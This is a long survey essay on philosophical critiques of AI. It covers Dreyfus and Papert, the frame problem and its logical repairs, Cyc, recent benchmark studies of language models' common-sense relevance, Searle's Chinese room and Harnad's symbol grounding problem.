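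Dreyfus took from Merleau-Ponty an account of how a skilled body organises what it perceives. One of Merleau-Ponty's examples is the typist, whose fingers find the letters although the typist may be unable to say where each letter is on the keyboard. Dreyfus's own examples show how anticipation shapes perception. A hazy film on an apple looks like dust to someone who believes the apple is wax and like moisture to someone who believes it is fresh. A person who expects water and sips milk tastes neither at first, but can tell whether the milk is fresh or sour once "milk" occurs to them. He argued that a program could not anticipate in this loose way, because it must either use a piece of information explicitly or ignore it.

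These examples are good evidence that expectation shapes perception, but weaker evidence that expectation requires a body. A program that assigns probabilities to its possible next inputs will also classify the same smudge differently in different settings.

Dreyfus argued that modern computers have so many possible states that Descartes's action test no longer gives much reason to believe in an immaterial soul. He suggested that people may instead differ from machines in having "an involved, self-moving, material body". If logic and planning grow out of the ability to move around and handle things, a program that begins with logic lacks the ability that logic depends on.

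### From novice to expert

The brothers also described how people acquire skill in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980), a report for the US Air Force. Slides from the University of Michigan list the stages in that version as novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery. The later version adds an advanced beginner after the novice and ends with the expert. Stuart Dreyfus's *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (2004) illustrates it with driving, among other skills.

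A novice driver learns rules based on features that anyone can recognise without experience, such as changing to second gear at ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner also uses the sound of the engine, which they learn to recognise through experience and which no list of features describes well. A competent driver has too much to attend to, so they adopt a plan. On a curving motorway exit, for example, they decide to focus on speed and work out whether to brake. They also feel responsible for the choice and are shaken if the car skids. A proficient driver on a wet curve feels at once that the car is going too fast but still has to decide what to do, while an expert eases off the accelerator without having to decide.

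On this account, people start with rules and later stop using them, so a program made of rules supplied by experts will perform like a beginner who never improves. But experts may still be following rules that practice has made fast and unconscious. Their inability to state such rules would not show that they have none, since native speakers cannot state most of the grammar of their language either. Dreyfus and Dreyfus replied that attempts to write down what a child understands about liquids and solids either presuppose more common sense or produce formulas too complicated to be in a child's head. They thought it more likely that the child, after years of play, recognises typical cases and responds in typical ways. That makes unconscious rules less plausible, but the five stages alone cannot decide the matter, because they describe how skill looks and feels, and the same experience could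 accompany either mechanism.

### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, wrote the fullest contemporary rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), which accused Dreyfus of technical incompetence. Papert also liked to recount Dreyfus's loss to a chess program. In 1965 Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and had reported that a ten-year-old novice beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 35 moves. In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, which won easily. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. His sentence does read that way, but he had also written that the boundary of what programs could do was near, and Papert asked what "near" meant if a program could cross it within two years.

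Papert saw two fallacies in Dreyfus's argument. The "superhuman human" fallacy is to hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. Dreyfus had said that a program for betting on horses would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person, because it would have to leave out factors such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's quarrel with the owner. Papert answered that people overlook such things too. The "unthinkable" fallacy is to conclude that no procedure exists because one cannot imagine it. Dreyfus had argued that interpreting language would be circular for a computer, since each word's meaning depends on the context, which consists of the other words. Papert replied that by this reasoning nobody could solve x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, because each unknown depends on the other, yet the solution is x = 100 and y = 1.

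The reply holds as logic but left a large practical gap, because in Papert's example someone had already written the equations, and nobody in 1968 could write them for a sentence. Papert did diagnose what was missing better than Dreyfus. He thought intelligence comes from a great deal of knowledge, so an intelligent system would have to be very large, and failures on the small computers of the day showed little about computers with a million times the capacity. He also distrusted introspection. He observed that a clear blue sky looks smooth although the retina is a mosaic of separate cells, so the feeling of taking in a chessboard at a glance reveals little about how the brain does it.

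Papert accepted that no program can do certain things, such as decide for every formula of predicate logic whether it is valid, but added that humans cannot either. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose claimed to have found a limit that applies only to machines. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that any consistent system of formal rules strong enough for basic arithmetic has a true sentence, G, that it cannot prove. Lucas argued that whatever machine someone proposes as a model of his mind, he can see that its G is true, so he is not that machine. The standard rebuttal, which goes back to Hilary Putnam, is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To assert G outright, Lucas would have to know that the system is consistent, and nobody could be sure of this for rules complicated enough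 to match a human mind. The argument also does not depend on having a body. If it succeeded, it would apply equally to a mathematician without a body, and giving a computer a body would not help it prove G.

### What became of the predictions

Dreyfus was right to doubt the timetable for AI. In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem, but neither had happened by 1967. Dreyfus was also right that hand-written rules would work badly for ordinary language and for recognising things by sight.

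Dreyfus was wrong about the limits of chess programs. He had argued that a program relying on rules of thumb could improve only so far, even in principle, because its definitions of terms such as "danger" would depend on one another. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by counting out about 200 million positions a second. Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network picks out promising moves, and it then searches tens of thousands of positions a second, where its strongest conventional rival searched tens of millions. This is very close to Dreyfus's description of good chess as zeroing in followed by counting out. Dreyfus had also asked why a player would switch between the two methods. AlphaZero suggests that a quick, rough process and a slow, exact one are useful together, and that both can run on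 a digital machine.

Dreyfus already knew about learned networks. In the 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt had built perceptrons, networks that learned to sort patterns from examples. Papert and his colleague Marvin Minsky attacked them in a 1969 book. Dreyfus and Dreyfus complained that readers took the book's theorems to rule out the whole approach, though the theorems covered only networks with a single layer. When interest in networks with several layers revived in the 1980s, the brothers thought these networks might show that people act intelligently without having a theory of the world. They cited a network Geoffrey Hinton had trained to learn family relationships. A few of its units corresponded roughly to features people use, such as generation or nationality, but most had no meaning that anyone could state.

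Whether such networks refute Dreyfus depends on what counts as writing a skill down. A trained network is a program that runs by exact rules of arithmetic. If any program that reproduces a skill has formalised it, networks are steadily refuting him, and he did claim in 1965 that no digital computer could be capable of everyday language. If formalising a skill means stating rules about its subject matter, such as rooks or playpens, networks support him, because their makers wrote no such rules. Dreyfus made the distinction he needed in his 1972 book, where he remarked that a program simulating a network of neurons is not a program of heuristic rules. But his argument separated digital machines from brains, when it should have separated stated rules from learned responses.

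The Dreyfus brothers did not expect learning alone to be enough. They noted that a network that generalises in an unexpected way is, like Wittgenstein's pupil, correctly continuing the pattern by its own standard of what counts as the same. They concluded that a network would share the human standard only if it shared human needs and emotions and had a similar body that could be injured. Language models are evidence against this, since they solve riddles and translate the sentence about the box in the pen without such a body. But they learned from text written by people who have one, so they may have acquired the human standard indirectly.

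## The frame problem and the problem of relevance

Symbolic AI researchers had independently found a narrow, precise version of Dreyfus's complaint that programs cannot tell what matters in a situation, which they called the frame problem. It began as the question of how to state what an action leaves unchanged. Philosophers later broadened it into the question of how any thinker picks out the few beliefs that matter now from everything it believes.

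### What an action leaves alone

When the blocks planner applies an operator, it keeps every fact that the operator does not mention. Ordinary logic has no such convention. If a programmer writes down only the effects of each action as logical statements, one can prove that the hand holds A after pickup(A). One cannot prove that B is still on the table, because the statements are consistent with a world in which lifting A makes B vanish.

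John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. They were trying to prove that a person could start a conversation by looking up a number in the telephone book and dialling it, but they could not conclude from their premises that the person still had a telephone after looking up the number.

The obvious remedy is to add a statement, called a frame axiom, for every fact that an action leaves unchanged, such as "if B was on the table before pickup(A), B is on the table afterwards". With two blocks there are nine possible facts: each block may be on the table, clear, in the hand or on the other block, and the hand may be empty. There are four possible actions, because the hand can pick up either block or stack either on the other. That makes 36 pairs of an action and a fact. Each pickup changes four facts and each stacking changes five, so 18 pairs involve a change and the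 programmer needs frame axioms for the other 18.

| | Two blocks | Ten blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Possible facts | 9 | 121 |
| Possible actions | 4 | 100 |
| Pairs of action and fact | 36 | 12,100 |
| Pairs in which the action changes the fact | 18 | 490 |
| Frame axioms needed | 18 | 11,610 |

Variables shorten the list because one statement can cover every block, so eight general statements are enough for a table of any size. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that the total still grows roughly as the number of kinds of action times the number of kinds of property. A household robot with 100 kinds of action and 1,000 kinds of property would need nearly 100,000 statements, most of them as trivial as "painting a chair does not move it".

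### How logicians repaired it

McCarthy and Hayes suggested attaching facts to a "frame" and describing each action only by the facts it changes, with the rest presumed unchanged. STRIPS put this into practice. The default takes little storage or computation, but it handles indirect effects badly. Suppose a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard and there is a spoon in the cup. If the operator updates only the cup's location, the robot's list of facts still has the spoon in the cupboard. The designer can add an effect for spoons, but must anticipate the case first. The AI researcher Drew McDermott called this default the "sleeping dog" strategy, after the advice to let sleeping dogs lie, and most symbolic AI programs used some version of it.

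Logicians wanted to state the presumption that a property stays as it was unless there is evidence that the action changed it. Classical logic cannot express this, because adding a premise to a classical argument never removes a conclusion. If we conclude that moving a chair leaves its colour unchanged, we cannot withdraw that conclusion on learning that the chair went into a vat of paint. McCarthy and others therefore developed logics for default reasoning, which allow such withdrawals. McCarthy's method was to assume that the world contains as few exceptions to the defaults as the known facts allow.

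In 1987 Steve Hanks and McDermott, both at Yale, showed that this could go wrong in a very simple story. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at Fred, who is alive at the start. Shooting a loaded gun at Fred kills him. We expect the gun to stay loaded during the wait and Fred to die. In this history, Fred's death is the one exception to the rule that things stay as they are. But a history in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives also has one exception, so counting exceptions gives no reason to prefer the first.

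Ray Reiter, a logician at the University of Toronto, published a neater solution in 1991. He wrote one statement for each kind of fact, listing everything that can make it true or false. In the blocks example, the hand is holding x after an action if and only if the action was pickup(x), or the hand was already holding x and the action did not stack x on anything. Five such "successor-state axioms" cover the blocks world, and a new kind of action has to be added only to the axioms for the facts it affects. The method also handles the shooting story correctly, because the axiom for "loaded" lists the actions that unload a gun, and waiting is not among them.

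Successor-state axioms solve the technical problem if the designer can list every way in which each fact can change. Researchers had to do further work on simultaneous actions, chance outcomes and indirect effects, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges the technical problem "more-or-less solved". The designer of the blocks planner can easily list every way the facts can change, but the designer of a robot that has to work in an unfamiliar kitchen cannot.

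### Which beliefs matter now

Philosophers took up the frame problem because of cases like the kitchen. Some specialists thought the philosophers were stretching the term. Lormand (1998) wrote in the encyclopedia entry *Frame Problem* that it had come to cover objections to computational theories of mind that were "merely superficially related" to the original problem. The original problem concerns how to write facts down, while the philosophers' problem concerns how to find the ones that matter. But the two are connected, because Reiter's method assumes that somebody already knows what could make a difference.

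Daniel Dennett illustrated the wider problem in 1984 with a story about three robots. The first learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out. It knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that moving the wagon will move the bomb. Its designers then build a robot that deduces the consequences of its plans. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is working on another useless proof, when the bomb goes off. The third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It is sitting outside the room, explaining that it is ignoring the thousands of consequences it has found to be irrelevant, when the bomb goes off.

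The first robot's mistake is easy to fix with a rule that whatever is on a wagon moves with it. The third robot's failure is more instructive, because the robot has the right rules for relevance and applies them to one consequence after another. People do not seem to consider the colour of the walls at all, so they do not need to reject it as irrelevant.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, unlike Dreyfus, believed that thinking is computation over sentence-like representations, yet he doubted that any such computation could handle relevance. In his view, anything a person believes may bear on anything else, much as a discovery in one science may upset a theory in another, so a thinker cannot exclude any belief in advance. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Fast search does not solve it. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction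 of a second, but someone must first work out that bananas and mandolins are relevant to the question.

Fodor also attacked the presumption that most things stay the same. He defined a *fridgeon* as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is on. Switching it off therefore changes a fact about every particle in the universe. A logician can state this effect in one line, so fridgeons cause no technical trouble, but they show that "most things stay the same" holds only for a suitable choice of vocabulary. The programmer made that choice for the blocks planner by including "clear" and leaving out fridgeons. In an open world, a robot would either inherit its builders' choice or need some way of making its own.

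Dreyfus held that people find the world already organised by their needs, interests and bodily capacities. This would explain why they do not describe it in terms of fridgeons, which have no bearing on any of these. The explanation is plausible, but it leaves open whether a machine could get an equally good vocabulary in another way, for example by learning which descriptions help it predict what happens next.

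### Minsky's frames and Dreyfus's regress

Marvin Minsky's proposal in the 1970s was to store knowledge in packets, one for each typical situation. He called these packets frames too, though they have little to do with frame axioms. A frame for a birthday party would list its essential features and fill in the rest by default, so that a program reading about a party could assume a cake and presents unless the text ruled them out. According to Dreyfus, Minsky was convinced that a few million facts would be enough for common sense. Dreyfus replied that the difficulty lay in knowing which of those facts were relevant, and that frames only moved it. His argument has five steps:

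1. To act sensibly, a program must use the stored facts that bear on its present situation.
2. A frame supplies those facts only after the program has selected that frame.
3. The program is not in a situation as a person is, so it has to select a frame by recognising features of the situation.
4. Which features count depends on the context. Candles suggest a party if there is a cake, and a power cut if there is a torch.
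5. So the program needs another frame to tell it which features count, then another to select that one, and so on without end.

The last step does not follow. Context can influence a choice without the chooser first looking up a description of it. A program could weigh candles, cake, torch and darkness all at once and settle on the frame that best fits the combination. The same answer stops Ryle's regress of rules.

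Heuristics can stop the regress in the same way. McDermott pointed out that people often fail to foresee what their actions will bring about, so a program that stops looking early and sometimes goes wrong has the same kind of flaw. Fodor accepted that human thinking has limits but objected that this doesn't explain where to set them. A program that always stops after ten facts escapes the regress, but its answers will be poor unless the right facts are usually among the ten. In the 1960s and early 1970s, researchers mostly avoided this problem by building "micro-worlds", such as tabletops with blocks, in which they had decided in advance what could be relevant.

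Learning is more promising, and Dreyfus's own account of human beings depends on it. Following Merleau-Ponty, he argued that experience changes how situations look to people. Someone who has found their way around a city for years sees its streets differently and does not need to consult stored facts about them. If experience can do this for a brain, the regress is no objection to a machine that also learns what to respond to. Dreyfus still objected that the machines he knew responded only to a small, fixed set of features. He raised this objection even to the robots of Rodney Brooks, who claimed that they avoided the frame problem by having no inner description of the world to update.

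### Cyc

Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, to write common sense down in a formal language. He led it until he died in 2023. Its staff entered facts that encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them, such as that nobody can be in two places at once. Lenat expected that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading.

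In 1986 Douglas Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project puts the total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars. The company that took over Cyc in the 1990s sold it for specialised uses and kept going, but Cyc never became able to teach itself from ordinary text. Gryz's *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* mentions the harsh criticism Cyc drew for using so many resources with such modest results.

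Cyc's builders ran into the problem of relevance as the system grew. They divided its assertions into thousands of "microtheories", each holding for a particular context, so that vampires could exist in one and not in another. Because general logical search was too slow, they also wrote more than a thousand special-purpose reasoning modules. Users had to specify a microtheory for each question, so a person often made the selection that Dreyfus said a program could not make for itself.

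This history fits Dreyfus's prediction, though it does not prove his argument. A defender of Cyc could say that it was still too small, or that its staff entered the wrong knowledge. Papert may have been right that intelligence needs a very large amount of knowledge. Language models have far more knowledge than the programs of his day, and nobody entered it by hand.

### Language models and everyday relevance

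Language models run into some of the same problems as symbolic AI. *ProRAC* (2025) presents a method that uses a language model to track how a situation changes as actions occur, and its error analysis found that many wrong answers matched these problems. Some errors concerned facts that an action leaves unchanged (the frame problem). Others concerned an action's indirect effects (the ramification problem) or the conditions that must hold before it can work (the qualification problem).

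A question that spread online in February 2026 is an example of the qualification problem. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Four chatbots all recommended walking, though the car has to be at the car wash. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, reports that people discussing the post connected it with McCarthy and Hayes's frame problem.

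A correct answer to this question proves little, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Model Says Walk*, because a model might simply favour driving. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small change removes the hidden condition. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk. They scored each model by how often it chose the cautious option when the condition applied, minus how often it chose that option when the condition did not apply. Human raters scored 0.867, though their ratings had also determined which questions went into the test. The best of the ten models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.876, and the others ranged from 0.41 to 0.84. Claude Opus 4.6 always chose the cautious option when the condition applied, but also chose it 18% of the time when the condition did not. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new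 tyres put on a car, the models chose driving in only 46% of trials on average.

Tests of seven models with public weights also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. If a model had treated the car's presence as a requirement, distance would have made no difference. In all seven, the preference for walking fell as distance grew, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, and the need for the car only increased the preference for driving at a given distance. Six of the seven switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The models had learned that the car matters, but they weighed it against the distance.

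Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out but full of distracting numbers, such as a plan for fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The best model avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, but they had kept the questions that made a model fail, so this figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. When asked again without the misleading task, the models could often supply the fact they had ignored. This is Dreyfus's point against Minsky, that having a fact differs from knowing when it matters, and it applies to a kind of system neither man had in view in the 1970s.

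Newer models do better. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes the benchmark of the same name, a set of 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of them trick questions. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and a September 2026 summary by Tabbit puts Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6%, which is roughly level given how few people were tested. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, the five best models answered 96 to 98% of very easy questions correctly on a single attempt. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question.

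Whether this solves the wider frame problem depends on how one states it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it as the question of how sentence-like representations could capture relevance that is open-ended and depends on context. Language models leave that question unanswered, because nobody writes such representations for them. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) describes their common sense as a vast store of causal knowledge with no explicit structure. But the question may only be pressing for a system that has to search its facts for the relevant ones. A language model's knowledge is spread through its weights rather than stored as a list to search, and computing the next word takes about the same time whichever facts are relevant. It could not get stuck as Dennett's third robot did, but it could still give the wall's colour too much weight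 and the bomb too little, which is the kind of mistake seen in the car-wash tests.

Models also get help from the people who question them. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, gave 13 models ten facts about a city and asked which were relevant to the route to the library. Several commercial models scored high. But Oka had already chosen the ten facts and told the models that some could be ignored, which removed most of Fodor's problem.

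Pictures come with less of this sorting done. In Kelly and colleagues' test, 73% of the wrong answers came from questions about images, but miscounting the coffee mugs in a photograph is a failure to see and may have nothing to do with relevance. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) comes closer to testing relevance, with questions about what a scene implies. One photograph shows a long run of law journals on library shelves, and the question is whether two more would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but three leading models answered on every attempt that there was too little space.

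## How symbols get their meaning

The blocks planner would work just as well if a programmer replaced "clear" with "glorp" and "ontable" with "fizz" throughout, because it matches symbols by their shape. People reading the output know that ontable(A) is about a block and a table, but the planner works without that knowledge. John Searle and the psychologist Stevan Harnad both argued from facts like this that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding them. They disagreed about whether a body with senses would help.

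### The Chinese room

Searle was responding to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, using a stored outline of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI held that such a program literally understood the story.

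Searle asked what it would be like to do what the program does. He imagined himself alone in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. People outside pass in a second batch and then a third, along with rules in English for matching characters by their shapes and handing certain ones back. Unknown to him, they call the three batches the script, the story and the questions, and they call what he hands back the answers. In time his answers look just like a native speaker's. He does equally well with stories and questions in English, which he understands, but in Chinese he is only matching shapes.

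The argument has four steps:

1. If strong AI is true, some program gives an understanding of Chinese to anything that runs it.
2. Searle, who knows no Chinese, could run any such program by following its rules by hand.
3. He would still not understand Chinese.
4. So no program gives an understanding of Chinese to everything that runs it, and strong AI is false.

Searle does not have to look inside a computer, because the first step of his argument covers anything that runs the program. Harnad (2001) points out in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* that the argument turns functionalism's main attraction against it. If the material makes no difference, a single case of running the program without understanding refutes the theory. Anyone who objects that Searle is the wrong kind of thing to run the program concedes that the material matters.

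Searle most often heard the systems reply, which holds that the man is only one part of what runs the program, like the central processor of a computer. The whole system also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the store of characters, and it may understand Chinese even though the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know that the story was about hamburgers. Searle also argued that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, his stomach might count as understanding too, since digestion can be described as information processing.

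Memorising the rules does not settle the matter, because Searle assumes that he would understand whatever any part of him understood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports two replies to this assumption. Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve them ourselves. David Cole imagines people outside asking, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not give Searle's height or breakfast. Cole argues that if anyone understands the questions, it is a different person created by the running program, and that Searle's ignorance of Chinese is not evidence about what that person understands.

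These replies show that Searle has not proved his conclusion, but they give little reason to think that anything in the room understands. Harnad grants that the argument is not a proof, but he finds it far-fetched that memorising many meaningless symbols would produce a second mind in someone's head. This may seem less far-fetched given how large the program would have to be, since intuitions about a man with a ledger are a poor guide to a system that can discuss anything.

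### A camera for the room

Supporters of another objection, the robot reply, accept that a computer shut in a room understands nothing. They propose putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs that can walk around, hammer nails and eat. The robot would then interact with the things its symbols stand for.

Searle noted that anyone who makes this reply concedes that thinking is more than symbol manipulation. He then imagined the room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the robot's camera, and some of those he hands out drive its motors, but he doesn't know this and simply has more characters to match. He concluded that the ability to perceive and move "adds nothing by way of understanding" to the original program.

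This argument applies as much to the proposal to fix symbolic AI by giving it a body as to symbolic AI itself. If Searle is right, better cameras and more flexible limbs only give the system more symbols to process. A body would help only if something in it had causal powers like those of the brain, and he saw no reason to expect a camera and a few motors to have them.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) develops this line with an argument from Alexander Lerchner, who writes of a "transduction fallacy". A robot's sensors turn light or pressure into voltages, which a converter calibrated by engineers turns into numbers. The program computes with the numbers, and motors turn the results back into force. Since the program deals only with numbers, Lerchner holds that it is as cut off from the world as the man in the room. He is mainly arguing against the claim that such a robot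 would be conscious. Bishop and Nasuto think that the robot lacks a living body with a stake in its own survival. They cite a small robot that ran on cultured rat neurons and showed no sign of understanding. This is weak evidence, since a dish of neurons is far simpler than a rat's brain and nobody would expect it to understand much.

Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle that running the right program is not enough for having beliefs. However, he thought Searle had shown only that a little man passing notes is the wrong kind of connection between symbols and the world, not that every connection is wrong. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right connection was, but Harnad later proposed one.

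### The dictionary-go-round

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, began by saying what he meant by a symbol system. His definition has eight parts:

1. The system contains physical tokens with arbitrary shapes, such as marks on paper or events in a computer.
2. It manipulates them by explicit rules.
3. The rules are themselves tokens or strings of tokens.
4. The manipulation depends only on the tokens' shapes, not on what they mean.
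5. It consists of combining and recombining tokens according to the rules.
6. Some tokens are simple.
7. Others are strings composed of simple ones.
8. Someone can systematically interpret the whole system, including its rules, as being about something.

The blocks planner meets all eight conditions, but a thermostat does not, because it behaves as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees" without containing any such rule. Harnad thought neural networks also fall outside the definition, because their connections do not break down into parts with a systematic meaning. Johnston and Williams (2009), in *A formal framework for the symbol grounding problem*, argue that the eighth condition is the one that excludes them, since a network on a digital computer can meet the other seven. On their reading, Harnad's criticism applies to systems like theorem provers, whose symbols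 a person can read one by one, and not directly to everything a computer does.

The eighth condition requires only that someone can interpret the symbols, as a reader interprets the marks in a book without the book understanding them. Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning for the system itself and not only for its users, and called this the symbol grounding problem.

Harnad illustrated the symbol grounding problem with two tasks. In the first, you have to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters you look up leads only to more strings, and you never learn what any of them mean. This is difficult but perhaps not hopeless. Scholars have deciphered ancient scripts with not much more, but they already had a first language, experience of the world and some idea of what the writers were likely to discuss. In the second task, you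 have to learn Chinese from the same dictionary as your *first* language. Harnad thought this was impossible, and that a purely symbolic program was in the same position, even with access to all of Chinese literature. Language models trained on text have since made that last claim much more pressing.

Harnad regarded the frame problem as a symptom of missing grounding. A program may describe a scene sensibly and then fail to infer that a telephone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room. In his view, giving it more facts only adds symbols defined by other symbols. That diagnosis is too broad, because Reiter's axioms let a program infer that the telephone is still there without grounding any of its symbols. In a better example from Johnston and Williams, an ungrounded program cannot work out which letter an upside-down M resembles unless someone has stored the answer, because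 it has a token for M but not M's shape.

### Horses, stripes and zebras

Harnad thought designers could not simply add cameras and motors to a finished reasoning program, because picking out the things that symbols refer to is most of the problem. He proposed building up from the senses instead, using three kinds of representation.

*Iconic* representations are copies of what reaches the sense organs, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. By comparing them, a creature can tell two animals apart and judge how alike they are. It cannot identify the animals from these copies alone, because the possible horse shapes are endless and blend into those of mules and donkeys. To identify a horse, it needs a *categorical* representation, which keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from anything it might mistake for one. Harnad thought that people learn most of these features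 by trial and error, and that a neural network could learn them the same way, from iconic representations and feedback about their names. The name "horse" is then connected to whatever the learned features pick out. *Symbolic* representations are strings of such names, which express that one category belongs to or overlaps with another.

Suppose a woman has learned from experience to recognise horses and stripes, but has never seen or heard of a zebra. If a friend tells her that a zebra is a horse with stripes, she can identify one the first time she sees it and distinguish it from a brown horse or a tiger. The word "zebra" inherits its connection to the world from "horse" and "stripes", and any word she learns by means of "zebra" inherits that connection in turn. Harnad found a Chinese dictionary whose entry for "zebra" amounts to "striped horse".

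Defining a zebra as a horse with stripes is slightly too broad, because a horse in a striped blanket also fits. Excluding it requires more words, such as "coat" or "skin", which also need grounding. A more general objection comes from Wittgenstein, who argued that no single feature is common to everything people call a game. If the same is true of horses, there is no common feature for a horse detector to find. Harnad replied that nobody had yet searched properly for such features, and that introspection was the wrong way to search. Neural networks have since learned to recognise horses in photographs, which partly supports him, because something in the images does separate horses from other animals, even if nobody can say what it is.

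The body plays only a small part in Harnad's proposal. He set motor skills aside, assuming that what he said about the senses would also apply to them. A creature that could see and learn names but hardly move could apparently ground the word "horse" quite well.

### Whether sensing is symbol manipulation

In *Minds, Machines and Searle*, Harnad (1989) accepted Searle's Chinese room argument that running a program is not enough for understanding, and he rejected the systems reply, but he disagreed with Searle about robots. Searle held that a robot's camera would only give the program more symbols. Harnad answered that "there are codes and there are codes, and not all of them are symbolic." The word "horse" stands for horses only by convention, whereas the pattern on a retina depends physically on the animal in front of it and keeps something of its shape.

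Harnad gave the example of a thermostat, in which a computer could decide when to switch on the furnace but could not replace the thermometer or the furnace. A simulated thermometer does not measure the temperature of a room. Harnad concluded that a robot's sensors do something that no one can do by following rules, so Searle's Chinese Room argument does not extend to the whole robot. If Searle processes the output of the robot's camera, he is doing only part of what the robot does. If he does the camera's work himself, he has to look at the world, and so he sees the horse that the symbol refers to.

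Searle could reply that he does everything the program does, and the program was his target. Harnad would agree that the program alone understands nothing. They disagree about the robot as a whole, where Searle's case is weaker than it was against the systems reply, because he could memorise the contents of the room but cannot memorise a camera. He has to infer that the robot understands nothing from the fact that he, one part of it, understands nothing.

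Searle's best remaining point is that the program receives only digits, whatever the camera does. But if the camera were pointed at a horse and Searle knew how to lay out the digits on squared paper and shade each square accordingly, he would get a picture of the horse, whereas no rearrangement of the Chinese characters for "hamburger" would show him a hamburger. The engineers chose the scale of the numbers, but the pattern depends on what is in front of the camera. Lerchner is therefore wrong that converting signals into numbers cuts the program off from the world. Searle could recognise the horse by looking at the picture and remembering other horses, but the program still needs some way to recognise it.

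Sensors alone are not enough on Harnad's account either. Johnston and Williams observe that every variable in an industrial robot's control system can have one fixed meaning, such as the position of a joint. The engineers supply that meaning, much as a programmer supplies the meaning of "clear". To satisfy Harnad's account, the robot would need to have learned what its signals indicate.

### How few words need grounding

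Harnad's proposal works only if some words get their meaning directly from experience. To measure how few such words could be enough, he and his colleagues later treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps to define. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014), they looked for the smallest set of words from which a reader could learn all the others by looking up definitions in the right order.

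Circular definitions are the only obstacle to learning words from a dictionary. If a dictionary defines "good" as "not bad" and "bad" as "not good", a reader who knows neither word is stuck. A reader who knows one of them can learn the other. The words a reader must already know to learn the rest therefore have to include at least one from every circle. The researchers first discarded words that appeared in no remaining definition, repeating this until they could discard no more, which left about a tenth of each dictionary. They then searched those words for the smallest set that includes at least one from every circle.

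| Dictionary | Words analysed | Left after discarding | Smallest set found | Share of words analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 | 1.5% |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 | 1.5% |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 | 1.3% |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 | 1.5% |

The smallest sets are so hard to compute that, after several days of calculation, the sets found for the two larger dictionaries are only close to the minimum size. Each dictionary also has a huge number of different sets of the minimum size, so there is no single list of basic words. The researchers simplified considerably by using only the first meaning of each word and ignoring word order and grammatical words such as "if" and "not".

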